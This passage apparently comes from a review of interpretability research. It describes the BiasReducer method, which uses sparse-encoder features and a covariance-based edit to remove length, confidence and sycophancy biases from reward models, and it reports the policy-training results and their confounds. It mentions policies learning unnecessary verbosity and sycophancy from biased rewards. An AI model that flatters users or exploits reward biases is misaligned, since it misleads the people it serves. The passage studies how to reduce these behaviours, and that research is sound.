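No published study appears to have removed a feature found by an ordinary SAE from a reward model and trained policies with all of these controls. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) came closest in *BiasReducer*. They trained a sparse encoder on the differences between the hidden states of chosen and rejected answers, and assigned in advance some of its features to properties such as length, confidence and sycophancy. They used measured differences between answers, together with rewritten versions, to train each of these features to represent its assigned property. This avoids having to name features after training, but the method can find only biases that someone thought to list.

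The edit doesn't use the feature's own direction. For each property $a$, the researchers compute the covariance $C_a$ between the hidden state and the feature's activation $z_a$, and then change the reward direction to

$$w' = w_r - \lambda\,\frac{w_r \cdot C_a}{C_a \cdot C_a}\,C_a,$$

leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero. With $\lambda = 1$, the new direction is at right angles to $C_a$, so that

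$$\mathrm{Cov}(r', z_a) = w' \cdot C_a = 0.$$

The edited score no longer varies with the feature on the data used for the edit. If those data were the reference policy's answers to a single prompt, the covariance rule would predict no initial change in the feature's average activation. In practice, the data are a general collection of preference pairs, and the researchers choose the $\lambda$ that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy by more than a fixed amount.

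The researchers edited five reward models, raising average accuracy on three bias benchmarks by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points. They then trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, separately on the original and edited rewards from one of the five models, which was based on Mistral-7B. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the results, so the measurement did not depend on the encoder used for the edit. They report that the edited reward led to less unnecessary verbosity and sycophancy, with answers of similar quality.

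This is direct evidence that an edit guided by sparse features can change what a policy learns. It doesn't show that the features themselves caused the change, because $C_a$ includes everything that tends to accompany a property. If correct answers in the preference data are often long, for example, removing the covariance with length also removes some of the reward for being correct. Separating these effects would require comparing the edit with one along the feature's own direction and with a random edit that changes the scores by as much. The policy results may also be larger than they would be with other reward models. The Mistral model had been unusually prone to choosing style over substance, and the edit raised its accuracy on a benchmark of such conflicts from 20.3% to 56.1%.
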